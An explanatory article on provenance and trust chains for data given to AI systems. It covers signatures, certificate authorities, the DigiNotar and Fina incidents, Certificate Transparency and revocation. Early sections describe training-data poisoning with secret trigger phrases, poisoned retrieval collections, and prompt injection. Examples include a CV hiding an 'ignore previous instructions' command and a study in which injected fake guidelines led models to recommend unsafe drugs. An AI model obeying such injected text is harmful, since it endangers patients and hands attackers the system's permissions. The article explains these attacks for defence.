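# Provenance and trust chains for data supplied to AI systems

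## What provenance can establish about data given to an AI system

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. It matters for AI because a model's behaviour depends on data that its developer mostly did not write, including the web pages it learned from, the documents it consults while answering a question, and the messages users type. Some of this data is wrong or out of date, and a small amount comes from people who want the system to misbehave.

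Web browsers have long used cryptographic signatures, and certificates from organisations that the browser's maker trusts, to check that a server really belongs to, for example, the user's bank. Standards bodies, companies and governments now propose the same tools for AI data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, digital signatures, certificate authorities and an append-only log of changes to the data. These tools are good at showing who signed a file and that its bytes have stayed the same. They are much weaker at showing whether anyone may use the file, whether an AI system should follow instructions in it, and whether it is correct.

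### How data gets in

A model learns from a training set, a large body of examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the power to insert or modify some of those examples "training data control". An attacker can use it for data poisoning, which means planting data to teach the model behaviour the attacker wants, such as dropping its safeguards in response to a secret phrase or giving bad answers on one chosen subject. The attacker often does not need to break into the developer's computers. Some publishers of datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. Even a small amount of planted data can have an effect. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which misinformation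 in 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) made a model more likely to write medically harmful text. Poisoning can affect every user of the model and, as NSA points out, further models that people build on it. However, the attacker has to act before training and cannot be sure how the planted text will affect the model.

Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who controls a document in the collection can change the answers to particular questions without altering the model. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, credits Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG with the first attack that corrupts the collection this way. A planted document can also contain instructions, for instance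 to send the user's private information elsewhere.

The prompt holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's messages. In an agent (a system that acts through software tools), it also holds the results that each tool returns. Prompt injection is text in supplied data that a model obeys even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it. An attacker who gets such text into the prompt may be able to use any of the system's permissions, such as permission to read patient records or change a medication list. NIST says this weakness exists because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels.

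### A dosage guideline and its copies

Suppose a national medicines agency publishes a guideline setting the maximum daily dose of a drug at 10 mg. A company's web crawler copies the guideline into a training set. A hospital pharmacist loads the same PDF into the index that the hospital's question-answering system searches. A doctor pastes a paragraph of it into an AI assistant's prompt, or the assistant fetches the page with a search tool. The agency controls none of these copies. Any of them may be a forgery, an altered version of the real guideline, or an accurate copy of a guideline the agency has since withdrawn.

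| Point of entry | Forged copy | Altered copy | Withdrawn copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | An attacker buys a domain from a dataset's address list and serves a fake guideline there. | A mirror site changes 10 mg to 100 mg before the crawler visits, or an insider edits the stored dataset. | The crawler collects last year's edition from an archive, or the agency withdraws the guideline after training. |
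| Retrieval index | Someone with upload rights adds a document under the agency's name. | Text-extraction software loses a decimal point, or an intruder edits the stored passage. | The agency replaces the guideline and nobody updates the index. |
| Prompt or tool result | A search tool returns a page that imitates the agency's. | Malicious code in the browser rewrites the doctor's message before it reaches the model. | A saved prompt template still quotes the old limit. |

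Withdrawn copies are the hardest to notice, because nothing in the file changes on the day the agency withdraws it.

Some experimental evidence on forgeries in the prompt comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), which simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in twelve clinical scenarios. Software added an injection to the patient's message partway through the conversation. For the most dangerous drugs, the injection included invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of 108 without one. A follow-up attack that imitated malicious browser code got three flagship models of 2025 to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15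 runs. Fifteen runs is a small number, and newer models may do better. The attack also combined false evidence with hidden instructions, so the results do not show how much effect a forged guideline has alone. Still, Lee and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably tell a real source from a fabricated one in the proper format, which is a reason to have something outside the model check the source.

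### Five questions that people run together

Calling a guideline "verified" can suggest that someone has confirmed who issued it, that nobody has changed it since, that the AI system has permission to use it, that its text has authority to tell the system what to do, and that it is true. Usually somebody has checked only one or two of these.

Knowing who issued a document does not establish that its contents are true. NIST uploaded a corrected PDF of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks described above, in April 2025 and identified an error in the report in June, according to the report's publication page. The April corrections were minor, covering author affiliations and descriptions of figures, but anyone who saved the original March file has an authentic document that NIST has since corrected.

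In cryptography, integrity means that data has not changed since a given moment. A forged guideline has integrity in this sense if it reaches the hospital exactly as the forger wrote it. The term causes confusion because others use it more broadly. NSA quotes an intelligence-community lexicon that defines data integrity as how far people can trust data because of its provenance and pedigree. In NIST's taxonomy, an "integrity violation" is an attack that makes a model produce output to suit the attacker, so a file that passes every cryptographic integrity check can still cause one.

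Permission to use data is authorisation from a rights holder, or from a person whom the data describes, to collect it, train on it or retrieve it. A signature doesn't provide that permission. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper on signing models and datasets by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has an example in its own appendix. Contributors to the project must confirm that they are entitled to donate their material, and the project does not separately confirm it. So a reader can know exactly who published the paper and still have only the contributors' word that they had the right to put everything in it. Permission also doesn't establish that the data is accurate. If the medicines agency puts all its guidelines under an open licence, the licence covers the withdrawn edition as much as the current one.

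Authority to instruct is authorisation for a text to direct what an AI system does, rather than just inform it. It is easy to confuse with permission to use, since both sound like letting a document in. The Record, a security news site, describes a CV with hidden text instructing a recruitment system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant wrote the CV, nobody altered it, and the applicant wants the employer's system to read it, but none of this entitles the applicant to control the selection. Language models do not separate instructions from data unaided. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes them as a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between the two.

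The guideline's instruction "Do not exceed 10 mg a day" is addressed to doctors, and the hospital wants its assistant to pass it on. A sentence in the same PDF telling the assistant to email out the patient list would have no authority, even with the agency's genuine signature, because the hospital decides what its assistant does. The hospital's own standing instructions do have that authority, but they can still contain a wrong dose.

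Knowing that data is true does not settle the other questions either. A pirated copy of a subscription drug handbook may give the right dose, but the hospital still has no permission to index it. NSA quotes a caution that Content Credentials, which are signed metadata on the origin and editing of a media file, do not alone let a consumer determine whether the content is "true".

### What each cryptographic check proves

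A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common standard, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, changing 10 mg to 100 mg gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. To check a copy, the recipient computes its digest and compares it with the expected value. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, a preprint without peer review about software for running language models on local machines, writes the condition as

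$$|a| = b \;\wedge\; \text{SHA256}(a) = h$$

where *a* is the file, *b* its expected length and *h* its expected digest. The software refuses to start a model that fails the test. A match proves that the file is the one for which somebody computed *h*, and leaves open who that was. If the hospital takes both the PDF and the digest from a forger's website, the two will agree. Fisa accordingly labels a successful result "integrity_only" and treats a model's source and licence as mere declarations, since the software does not infer either from the bytes. There is a practical gap as well: someone could swap the file after the check and before its use.

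A public-key signature adds a link to a signer. The agency generates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It signs the guideline by feeding the guideline's digest and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns the signature, a short string of bytes. Anyone can then check the guideline against the signature and the public key, and the result is either "valid" or "invalid". A valid result proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but that person may have stolen the key. In the worked example in Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model*, a fictional phone maker called PhoneCo learns that a thief has stolen a competitor's key and released malicious updates with it, and wants to protect itself against the same thing.

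For a collection of files, the signer can hash each one and sign the list of hashes, called a manifest. In the check CoSAI describes, the recipient validates the manifest's signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares each with its entry. A recipient who needs only some of the files can check only those.

None of this shows whose public key it is. For that, the hospital needs a certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a name. A certificate authority (CA) receives a name (such as the agency's web domain), a public key, and evidence that the applicant controls the name. It then issues a certificate with an expiry date and its signature. The hospital checks the CA's signature, then uses the key in the certificate to check the guideline. It now knows that the CA vouched for the link between key and name. The hospital or its software supplier must still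 decide which CAs to accept, and the check may involve a chain of several certificates. A certificate does not show that the name's owner is honest, so a swindler who registers a domain that resembles the agency's can get a valid one.

An attestation applies the same mathematics to other statements. A named party writes a statement about a file, such as "this is the edition in force" or "this dataset contains no patient names", adds the file's digest and signs both. Checking the signature proves that the party made that statement about that file, so the wording matters. NSA urges organisations to consider requiring providers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. An honest provider can sign that even if its data contains poisoning that nobody has found yet.

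Signed statements often include a date, but the signer chooses it. To get a trusted timestamp, the agency sends the digest of its signed guideline to an independent service. The service adds the current time, signs the digest and time together, and returns the result without seeing the guideline. The timestamp proves that a file with that digest existed by that time, provided one trusts the service's clock and key. If a thief steals the agency's signing key in June, a signed guideline with a timestamp from March cannot be the thief's work. The timestamp does not show that the guideline was new in March or that it still applies.

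### Trusting A about P

CoSAI gives the general form of a signed claim as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and X can equally be a dataset or a guideline. P may be a digest, the process and inputs that produced X, or something looser such as a test score. Cryptography establishes that A attested to the claim, but we have only A's word that X has property P.

CoSAI advises consumers to decide first whether they trust A's identity and then to check the signature. If the signature is valid, they can believe the contents, and if a claim turns out to be false, they trust its author less. This order is sensible, but it suggests that trusting A is a single decision, when consumers have to consider A and P together. The medicines agency is the best possible source on which guideline it issued and a good one on the safe dose, but it has no special knowledge of whether a company's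 training set holds a clean copy. If the guideline reproduces a chart from a journal, the agency's statement that training on the chart is permitted may be weak evidence. Losing trust also deters lying only if the claimant will need people's trust again, and on the open web it is easy to take a new name.

The approach comes from the *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, an open-source system for tamper-evident logs. The model describes who relies on whom. A claimant makes a claim and signs it as a statement. A believer, whom security engineers more often call the relying party, acts on the claim and would not act if it were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter. With web certificates, the certificate authority (CA) is the claimant and the browser is the believer. Only the domain's owner knows whether they asked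 for the certificate, so the owner is the verifier and the browser acts on a claim it cannot check. The browser's maker acts as arbiter by dropping CAs that misbehave.

Sigsum's *Claimant model* applies the scheme to a data publisher, such as the medicines agency. The publisher claims that the data has a certain hash and "is produced by no-one but myself". Only the publisher can verify this, and there is no official arbiter, so a false claim can damage only the publisher's reputation. If a thief signs a fake guideline with the agency's key, only the agency can recognise the fake, and only if it sees what the hospital received. Public logs of signed statements are meant to make this possible.

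One statement often bundles several claims. PhoneCo's signed manifest contains only a hash and a version number, but Google TrustFabric identifies three claims in it: that the hash is that of a genuine update, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works and has no known attack vectors. PhoneCo's own security team can verify the hash and the version number, while an outside security company checks for malware. A signed dosage guideline also contains claims that are checked in different ways. The agency can confirm that it issued the text, anyone with a full list of editions can check whether a later one exists, and the dose itself has to be judged on the clinical evidence. Trillian also requires that a claim be falsifiable and that it can be derived from the statement alone. The claim "this dataset contains the file with digest *h*" meets these requirements,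 unlike "this dataset is trustworthy".

In Trillian's documentation, a believer can either act at once and rely on somebody checking afterwards ("trust but verify") or wait for the check ("verify before use"), depending on the stakes and the claimant's reputation. With AI data, the choice should also depend on how easily the believer can undo the action. A hospital can delete a forged guideline from its retrieval index within minutes of a warning, but it can't take back the advice its system has already given. A developer cannot as easily remove a page from a finished model. This is a reason to check training data before use, although training data is also the hardest to check. Goh and colleagues judge expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

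## How web security decides whom to trust

A browser that connects to the medicines agency's website usually has no earlier copy of the agency's public key. The server sends the key inside a certificate, and the browser decides whether to accept it by following signatures back to a certificate authority (CA) that the browser's maker chose in advance.

### The browser's check

A typical chain has three certificates. The site certificate binds the site's public key to its domain name, and an intermediate certificate authority (CA) signs it. The intermediate certificate binds that CA's public key to its name, and a root CA signs it. The root certificate is already on the user's device, in the root store, the browser's list of CAs that it accepts as starting points. CAs divide the work this way so that they can keep the root's private key offline, away from intruders, while the intermediate issues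 certificates every day.

A post by an internet infrastructure company, Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), includes a real site certificate. It covers cloudflare-dns.com and several other names, runs from 2 January 2025 to 21 January 2026, and gives an intermediate CA belonging to the company DigiCert as its issuer. A browser receiving it on 1 June 2025 would go through these steps:

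1. Look for the domain the user asked for in the certificate's list of names, and confirm that 1 June falls between its two dates.
2. Take the intermediate certificate, which the server also sends. Confirm that its name matches the issuer given in the site certificate, that it is in date, and that its holder may act as a CA. Then use its key to check the signature on the site certificate.
3. Find a root in the root store whose name matches the issuer given in the intermediate certificate, confirm that it is in date, and use its key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate.
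4. Have the server sign some data from the current connection with its private key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so sending one proves nothing about who is at the other end.

If a step fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. No other authority vouches for the root, which signs its own certificate. That signature adds no evidence that the root is trustworthy, and the browser accepts the certificate because it is in its trust store.

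A site certificate is mainly evidence that its applicant controlled a domain name when the CA checked. The CA typically gives the applicant a random value to publish, either at a set address on the website or in the domain's records in DNS, the public directory that turns names into network addresses. If the CA then finds the value there, it issues the certificate. This check doesn't require the CA to know what kind of organization the applicant is or to read the site.

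### What follows from a valid chain, and what doesn't

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a logic for working out exactly what a chain like this establishes. It separates authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorisation, which determines whom to trust with a given request. A "principal" is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, an organisation or a cryptographic key. "*K* says *s*" means that statement *s* carries a valid signature from key *K*. "*K* speaks for *A*", written *K* ⇒ *A*, means that whenever *K* says something, we may conclude that *A* says it too.

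A CA's power comes from what the paper calls the handoff rule. If one principal speaks for *A*, and it says that another principal speaks for *A*, we may conclude that the other one does. Let *A* be the agency's domain, and let the root, the intermediate and the agency's server have the keys *K*<sub>R</sub>, *K*<sub>I</sub> and *K*<sub>A</sub>. The browser starts with four premises:

$$
\begin{aligned}
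&K_R \Rightarrow A && \text{(from the root store)}\\
&K_R \text{ says } (K_I \Rightarrow A) && \text{(the intermediate certificate)}\\
&K_I \text{ says } (K_A \Rightarrow A) && \text{(the site certificate)}\\
&K_A \text{ says } s && \text{(what the server sends)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Applying the handoff rule to the first two premises gives *K*<sub>I</sub> ⇒ *A*. Applying it again, with the site certificate, gives *K*<sub>A</sub> ⇒ *A*, and therefore *A* says *s*. This conclusion holds only until one of its premises expires, so the browser checks the dates at every link in the chain.

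Suppose *s* is "the maximum daily dose is 10 mg". The browser now has "the agency's domain says that the maximum daily dose is 10 mg". To get from there to the dose itself, somebody has to add another premise. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, call it "*A* controls *s*" and define it as

$$
A \text{ controls } s \;:=\; (A \text{ says } s) \supset s
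$$

where ⊃ means "implies". It expresses trust in *A* on the truth of *s*. No certificate in the chain contains this premise, and longer keys or more careful CAs would not supply it. In their system, whoever runs a server writes it into an access list for each kind of statement. The hospital would have to do the same for the agency, accepting its word on some subjects and not on others.

Their logic also treats commands and facts alike. The statement *s* can be a fact, such as "*C*'s public key is *K*", or a command, such as "the file should be deleted". "*A* controls *s*" means that the server will believe *A* in the first case and obey *A* in the second. A valid chain therefore gives no protection against a hidden command on the agency's website. The hospital's assistant is safe only if the hospital has left the agency off the list for commands and something outside the model enforces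 that list.

The "speaks for" relation is also very broad, since it covers everything the key says. Lampson and colleagues mention a narrower version in which a key speaks for its owner only on certain statements, such as requests to read a file. A thief could do less damage with a key that spoke for the agency only about which guidelines are in force. An ordinary site certificate has no such limit on subject matter.

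CAs also sell extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which they check that an organisation legally exists and put its registered name in the certificate. Browsers used to display this name beside the web address, but most have since moved it out of sight. An EV certificate identifies a registered entity that the reader can complain about or sue if the company cheats. The check gives us better evidence of who *A* is, but no additional evidence that "*A* controls *s*". A swindler could lawfully register a company called National Dosage Guidance Ltd, pass every check with genuine documents, and publish invented doses under a correctly verified name.

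### One CA can vouch for almost anyone

The browser accepts the premise *K*<sub>R</sub> ⇒ *A* in the derivation for practically every domain *A*, not just the agency's. Lampson and colleagues concede that this premise may seem too strong, but explain why it is unavoidable. A CA that we trust to say which key belongs to the agency can name a key of its own and then make any statement as the agency. The root store contains many CAs, and a browser can confine one of them to certain domains but usually does not. An attacker can therefore go to whichever CA in the store has the worst security, so choosing its own CA carefully does little to protect the agency.

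The 1992 paper describes an alternative in which CAs form a tree that matches the tree of names, and each CA is responsible only for names below its own. Two users in the same company could then authenticate each other without trusting anyone outside it, following the principle that trust should be as local as possible. The designers also avoided a set of initially trusted keys, because each key has to be built in and maintained. The web instead uses such a set, and doesn't limit each CA to the names below its own.

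The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, showed the damage this can do. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, an intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June and reached the part with the CA servers on 1 July. The intruder's first rogue certificate was issued on 10 July. Investigators eventually counted 531 and warned that the list was incomplete. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on the certificates, including 26 for \*.google.com (any site directly under google.com) and 25 for www.cia.gov. DigiNotar's place in the root stores was enough for browsers to accept them.

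DigiNotar found the first forgeries itself on 19 July, nine days after they were made, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. It revoked the ones it found over the next eight days and believed by the end of July that it had contained the incident. But it had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which attackers used from early August to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the DNS servers that directed them to Google. Browsers checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar from 298,140 different network addresses, 95% of them Iranian. This count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because people can share an address or use several.

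On 28 August, 49 days after the first rogue certificate was issued, a Gmail user in Iran made the attack public by posting on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked Google's site. The forged certificate had a valid chain of signatures, but it failed certificate pinning, an extra check Google had built into Chrome for its own sites. A medicines agency with no such arrangement with browser makers would not have had this warning.

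DigiNotar had undergone the usual supervision. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Operation Black Tulip* that an independent auditor had examined the company every year against a European standard for CAs. Yet Prins reports that one fairly weak password opened all the CA servers, that the investigated servers had no antivirus protection, and that the public web servers ran outdated software. The intruder had also misused DigiNotar's extended-validation (EV) CA. The company name in an EV certificate is reliable only if the CA controls its own signing key, which DigiNotar no longer did.

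### Certificate Transparency and Merkle proofs

DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder deleted or altered records there. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could therefore never establish a full list of forgeries, and they concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs. Certificate Transparency (CT), which Cloudflare describes as a response to the hack, keeps the record outside the CA, in public logs run by independent organisations. A CA submits each certificate to these logs, and the log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to list the certificate. Many browsers now reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the purpose is to let anyone audit CAs and notice suspect certificates.

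This makes it hard for a CA to secretly issue a bad certificate that browsers will accept, but it doesn't stop the CA from issuing one. Someone, usually the domain's owner, still has to look for bad certificates.

The logs would be of little use if their operators could quietly drop an entry. To prevent this, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes built on hashes. Take a log of four certificates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with *H* as the hash function and ∥ meaning "joined to". The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the pair of results:

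$$
\text{root} = H\big(\,H(H(a)\,\|\,H(b))\;\|\;H(H(c)\,\|\,H(d))\,\big)
$$

(The real standard also adds a prefix to each input, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.) The operator signs and publishes the root of the tree, which is unrelated to a root CA. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *c*'s position and two hashes, *H*(*d*) and *H*(*H*(*a*) ∥ *H*(*b*)). The checker hashes *c*, joins the result to *H*(*d*) and hashes the pair, then joins that to the other supplied hash and hashes again. If the result equals the signed root, *c* is in the tree. Faking a proof for a certificate that is not in the tree would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible.

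The proof needs one neighbouring hash, called a sibling, for each level of the tree, and every level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log with 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels above the individual entries. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes

$$
30 \times 32 = 960 \text{ bytes}
$$

A plain list of all the entries' hashes would take about 34 gigabytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

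An operator can also give a short proof that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, but cannot produce this proof after deleting an entry. People holding signed timestamps from a log can demand proof of inclusion later, according to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an earlier draft of the standard from the IETF, the body that develops internet protocols. Web pages therefore don't have to wait for the log to answer, but when the browser connects, it has only the operators' promises and not yet a proof. An operator could also show one tree to browsers and another to the people watching for forgeries, with valid proofs for each, and go undetected until somebody compares the signed roots.

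### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the network address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its systems internally and had entered the addresses incorrectly. One certificate named its owner as TEST D.D., a company that does not exist. Most of the domains on the certificates had never been registered, so Fina evidently had not checked who controlled the names.

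Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them, but nobody raised the alarm until someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare then misjudged two private reports. Its staff took up the matter on 3 September, after Zhang (2025, *Incident Report*) described the certificates on a public mailing list and noted that three were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, four of them within five minutes of issuing them. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified the parties, and Fina revoked the last one after about eighteen hours.

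The delay casts doubt on the theory that owners will watch the logs, because Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells a service that alerts customers to certificates for their domains. Cloudflare gave three reasons for the failure: its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to network addresses, it had too many certificates to review alerts by hand, and it had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. A medicines agency has far fewer certificates to watch, but probably has nobody assigned to watch them.

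Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. It concludes that one rogue CA is enough to put everyone at risk, which is true if every root store contains that CA. Fina was in Microsoft's root store and on an EU trust list, but not in the root stores of Apple, Android, Mozilla or Chrome. An attacker with Fina's keys could have deceived only software that relied on a list containing Fina, and would also have had to intercept the traffic. However, much of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 is not a browser, and most such DNS software does not require a certificate to be in a public log. If Fina had not logged the certificates, these programs would still have accepted them, and outsiders might never have known.

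The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard now being tested, would make logging part of issuing certificates. Each CA keeps a log of everything it issues and signs the state of the log, and other parties add their signatures after checking that the log operates correctly. A site's certificate consists of those signatures and an inclusion proof. The change is mainly meant to reduce size, because signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are large and a conventional chain contains several of them. According to Google (2026), one signature can instead cover millions of certificates, and the browser receives a lightweight proof for the one it needs.

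The proofs in practice are a little shorter than the 960 bytes worked out above. In *MTC experiment early results*, Valenta describes a trial with 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome. The largest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, and Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web. The browser in the trial gets recent signed states of the log through its update service, so it already has something to compare the proof with. Software that adopts the new format would reject unlogged certificates. The format would not have made anyone notice Fina's certificates sooner, since they were in the logs all along.

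### Removing a CA

Each browser maker decides which CAs its browser accepts through a root programme, which admits CAs to the root store, sets conditions for staying there, and removes those that break them. CAs and browser makers also agree common rules, including rules for checking control of a name, through an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum. A CA that issues a certificate that breaks the rules has to explain publicly what happened and revoke the certificate (Nelson and Rowley, 2024, *The Entrust distrust*). The browser maker thus judges whether a CA is reliable about names on behalf of its users, most of whom have never heard of the CAs. The hospital needs the same sort of outside premise about whether the agency is reliable about doses.

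DigiNotar's removal was quick once the attack became public. The Dutch government renounced its trust in the company on 3 September 2011, six days after the Gmail user's post, and most browser makers that had not already dropped DigiNotar followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. But cutting off a CA also cuts off its honest customers, which in this case included the Dutch state. DigiNotar did not revoke most of its remaining public certificates until 1 November, and it still excluded those used for the tax administration. The tax administration accepted the remaining risk and took extra precautions.

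In 2024 Google removed a much larger CA, Entrust, from Chrome's default trust, though there had been no comparable break-in. Google cited public incident reports from the previous few years, which it said had "eroded confidence" in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity, according to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024). Keyfactor's *Google’s Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's complaint that Entrust had failed to keep its promises to improve. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) notes that Entrust had also been very slow to revoke faulty certificates. Sectigo and DigiCert, where Nelson and Rowley's article appeared, compete with Entrust for customers, so their commentary deserves some caution, but Google's stated reasons are on record.

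Google announced the decision in late June 2024 and later moved the cut-off from 31 October to 11 November. Certificates from before the cut-off continued to work until they expired, which gave websites time to find another CA. Chrome applied the rule by checking each certificate's earliest signed timestamp from a public log. A dishonest CA can write any start date into a certificate, but it would need a log operator's help to backdate that timestamp. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust. Cloudflare reports that Entrust kept selling certificates through a partnership with SSL.com, so the browsers were now relying on SSL.com.

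## How trust in a certificate or signature is withdrawn

Browser makers rarely remove a whole CA. More often, a CA has to revoke a single certificate, or cancel it before it expires, because someone has stolen the site's private key, the domain has changed hands, or the CA made a mistake. The CA can easily record the revocation, but informing every browser before an attacker uses the certificate has proved very hard.

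The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the common rules for website certificates, give a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate after it gets evidence that an outsider has the private key. It has up to five days for less urgent problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate. The rules don't require relying parties to check for revocation and include only a note that they "should check". A crawler that collects pages for an AI system is a relying party, and it checks for revocation only if its programmers made it do so.

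### Lists, queries and stapling

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list, checks the CA's signature and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is verifying. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 active lists from the CAs in Mozilla's root store, totalling 300 MB, which is too much for every browser to download every day. The lists also go out of date. A CA has to publish a new one within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but a browser may keep using an older copy for days.

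The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed answer such as "good" or "revoked". The answer is valid for a stated period, which the rules require to be between eight hours and ten days. Mozilla found that these queries delayed the start of a connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. The queries also put a heavy load on CAs. According to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in 2025.

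Privacy was a bigger problem. The CA learns from each query which site someone at a particular network address is about to visit, and browsers usually send the query unencrypted, so others on the network can read it too. The count of Iranian addresses in the DigiNotar case came from such queries. A government could use such records to find out who reads a banned newspaper. Let's Encrypt did not deliberately keep them, but Aas notes that a CA could keep them by accident or be forced by law to collect them.

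The browser also needs a rule for when the CA doesn't answer. If it refuses to connect, a breakdown at one CA takes all of that CA's customers offline. Browsers have therefore generally connected anyway, which engineers call soft fail. This defeats much of the purpose of the check, because an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a site can usually block the query to the CA as well. Entrust's *short lived certificates finally approved* (2023) cites the Google engineer Adam Langley, who in 2012 compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that works until it snaps in a crash. A soft-fail check still catches a site that keeps using a revoked certificate by mistake.

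With OCSP stapling, the website's server regularly fetches a signed response about the status of its own certificate and sends it to each browser along with the certificate. The CA no longer learns who is visiting the site, and the browser doesn't have to wait for a second connection. But a thief who runs a fake site with a stolen key can leave the response out, and a soft-fail browser will accept the certificate without it. The thief can also keep sending a "good" response from before the revocation until that response expires.

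A certificate can carry a flag called Must-Staple, which requires browsers to reject the certificate if no answer comes with it. This closes the first gap for sites that use the flag, but it doesn't protect against a certificate without the flag that an attacker gets from another CA. Very few sites asked for the flag, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* by ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt. Stapling also did not catch on with browser makers, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

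The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional for CAs and required them to publish revocation lists. Only one CA voted against it. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for Must-Staple certificates on 7 May 2025 and switched off its OCSP service on 6 August. It now publishes revocations only through lists, so the size of those lists is a problem again.

### Fitting every revocation into a browser

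Mozilla's CRLite compresses revocation lists so that Firefox can hold all of them on the user's device. Mozilla first builds a filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set but gives some false matches. The filter matches every revoked certificate and some good ones. Mozilla can identify the good ones because public Certificate Transparency logs list the certificates that exist. It runs all of these through the filter, finds the false matches, and builds a second filter that separates them from the revoked certificates. Firefox then checks each certificate locally, so the check does not reveal to anyone else which site the user is visiting.

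The download averages 300 kB a day, with a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Mozilla calls this a thousand times more efficient than downloading all the lists daily, but concedes that no browser does that. Chrome's system is a fairer comparison. Google sends Chrome users a hand-picked selection of revocations, which at the time of Mozilla's post took 600 kB and covered about 35,000 of some four million, or roughly 1%. This selection would be enough if it included every dangerous case, but Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably identify those cases because CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations.

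CRLite has been on for all desktop users since Firefox 137, and Mozilla has since prepared it for Firefox on Android. As its use rose from none to 80% of revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. This makes it the best of the methods so far for Firefox users, although the figures are Mozilla's own. But Firefox updates its data every 12 hours, and the CA may take 24 hours to publish a revocation, so a user can remain exposed for a day and a half after the CA learns of a theft. The site's owner may also take months to notice the theft, which delays the revocation further.

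### Letting certificates expire sooner

No one has to announce that a certificate has expired, because it contains its expiry date and every browser compares that date with its own clock. If the private key is equally likely to be stolen at any point in a certificate's lifetime *L*, the thief has on average *L*/2 left before the certificate expires. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, the longest allowed until March 2026, and 23.5 days for a 47-day certificate.

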